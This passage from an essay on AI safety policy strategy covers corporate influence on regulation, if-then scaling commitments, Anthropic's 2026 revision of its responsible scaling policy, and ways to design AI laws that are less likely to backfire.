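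Several readers objected. One thought advocates had already caused harm by working with the Biden administration, because Republicans then turned against policies they had previously had no strong views on. Another thought the Republican opposition was weak and would fade. Green-Lowe agreed that it had been careless to push for an executive order backed by only one party, but concluded that bipartisan advocacy is harmless. That conclusion is too strong, because a warning about AI can make officials in both parties want it sooner.

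*The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that researchers too often treat political will as fixed. Its author wants advocates to focus on the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will determine how much political will there is.

### How companies shape the debate

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Safety advocates would leave that influence unopposed if they stayed out of politics. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

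Most of them feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. People often accuse big AI companies of wanting strict rules that keep out smaller rivals, but this concern came up in only three interviews. One expert dismissed it, saying a company that can spend a billion dollars on training can afford to comply.

The experts most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
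|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academia | 10 | Fund research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Present the people who build AI as the ones who understand it |
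| Media | 7 | Influence the coverage that policymakers see |

Independent safety experts can counter several of these. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than officials do. Safety researchers are among the few outsiders who can challenge a company on those details, so their silence would do more harm than an ordinary campaigner's.

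The study shows what a small group of experts believed, some of whom Wei and colleagues found through personal contacts. It doesn't measure whether industry influence changed any law. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The study also predates the industry's main election spending, and only four experts named donations as an important channel.

### Technical research alone

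Many people who fear AI would rather work on making it safe than argue about it in Congress. Green-Lowe agrees that companies will readily adopt safety techniques that cost little. One of his readers thought this made research more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars. Shareholders gain nothing if AI kills them, so a company should use any solution that doesn't slow it down too much.

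Researchers have not yet found a way to keep a superintelligent system aligned with human interests. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for keeping such a system aligned, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week, thought its efforts were sincere but concluded that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people, as Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports.

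Research can make advocacy easier, because a cheaper safeguard is easier to require by law. But research can't give researchers more time. If a safeguard would arrive after the dangerous system, or cost more than competing companies will pay, someone has to change the conditions under which those companies compete.

### The rise of if-then commitments

Companies can also bind themselves through if-then commitments. A developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky helped the testing organisation METR develop the idea, and in September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish such a policy.

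Karnofsky defended these policies in his 2023 essay on pausing. He would have preferred an immediate global pause, but he feared that campaigners would get only a partial one. Under an if-then policy, development pauses only if agreed conditions are met, so people who think the danger is distant can support it, as can those who want to stay ahead of China. He acknowledged that governments might treat company policies as sufficient. He expected the policies to become a minimum for regulation if political support was strong, and thought they might be the best available protection if it was weak. Karnofsky disclosed in the essay that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in January 2025.

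Part of the plan worked. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven more companies adopted similar frameworks, which then became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without something like Anthropic's policy, the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

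### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

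It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused when the evidence was this unclear would seem to be raising a false alarm. He also says the promise to pause distorted the company's judgement. Pausing would have been very costly, so there was enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed the next threshold.

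Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals. Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on how the company compares with its competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses the lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained catastrophic risk but has not yet matched them.

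Critics mostly object to the broken promise. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the old commitments, some when deciding whether to support the company, and that breaking them makes future agreements harder. The old policy did let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. But Oliver Habryka, a critic quoted in the post, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

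Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

In November 2026, critics as different as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The word "quietly" is hard to defend, since Anthropic published the change and its reasons for it, and thezvi thanked the company for doing so. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic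 tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

Other companies have retreated too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but had reversed course by 2026. It also gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral told Axios that the index's method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

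Voluntary action therefore seems to work only for safeguards that don't make a company fall behind its competitors. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI promised to match it. But the steps that would slow everyone down need agreement between companies and countries. Competition law might forbid companies to coordinate their pace, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* points out, and only governments can remove that obstacle. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation.

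### Waiting for an incident

Advocates could also keep a low profile now and have policies ready for when an accident makes governments listen. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone recommends drafting rules that can't pass today, but says advocates should at the same time make better arguments for safety and find policies that serve goals governments already have. For example, preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks appeals to officials who care about national security and would help them notice early signs of worse dangers.

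Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch bill so soon after the Hugging Face breach that they had very likely drafted most of it beforehand. That would also explain why the bill might not cover the breach. A bill drafted in advance can move quickly, but someone still has to adapt it to what happened, and legislators are more likely to ask for help from people they already know.

An incident can also push safety off the agenda. Green-Lowe recalls that Congress was seriously considering a patients' bill of rights in the summer of 2001 but dropped it after the attacks of 11 September. The biggest weakness of waiting, however, is that the first incident large enough to make Congress act might be one people can't recover from.

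### Writing laws that are less likely to backfire

Advocates who do lobby can reduce the danger through the way they design a law.

**Capability triggers.** A rule that takes effect only when a model becomes dangerous should prevent a pause that comes too early and exhausts the public's patience. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's experience, which is discouraging because the tests were ambiguous and the company had a reason to judge its own models safe. A law could let outsiders judge instead, and apply the strict rules whenever they can't rule out the danger. The rules would then take effect earlier, since Anthropic could no longer rule out one danger in May 2025 but still couldn't demonstrate it nine months later. The case for outside judges rests on reasoning rather than on Anthropic's experience, because Anthropic judged its own models.

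**Rules that depend on rivals.** A country or company could promise to slow down if its rivals agree to do the same, which should keep a careful developer from handing them its lead. Rambler's *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей* reports that Anthropic would slow or stop if other leading labs verifiably did so too. If every lab made that promise, they might all stop together, or they might all continue while each waited for proof that the others had stopped. The promise is therefore of little use without inspection. Support for such promises comes mainly from game theory and the experiment in which players tended to copy each other's caution.

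A federal floor keeps a weak national law from blocking stronger state ones. Because of the tobacco record, this option has better historical support than the others, but it also gives companies less reason to accept the bill.

**Review dates.** Freitas-Groff's study of referendums suggests that policies last mainly because legislators forget about them. A fixed date for reconsidering a law should prevent that, though the study didn't test review dates. A review can also weaken a law. Similarly, Anthropic always described its policy as open to revision, and a revision removed its promise to pause. Automatic expiry makes most sense for a pause or a ban on state laws, where people fear it will last too long. For audits and incident reports, a compulsory review is safer, because the duties continue if Congress can't agree.

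Having sponsors from both parties should make it harder for a new government to treat safety as the other party's project. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order is an example of this danger, but it doesn't show how much party mattered, because an order is far easier to cancel than a law. Bipartisan support also doesn't guarantee success, as the defeat of Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah showed.

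**Admitting that a first law is not enough** should prevent the false sense of security that Governor Newsom warned about. In the carbon tax experiments, telling people how little the nudge would achieve worked, though the choices were hypothetical. Everyone who promotes the law has to make this admission. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that company policies could not replace regulation, and METR's first description of those policies included an escape clause. Many people still believed that Anthropic had promised to stop, because its employees had told them so.
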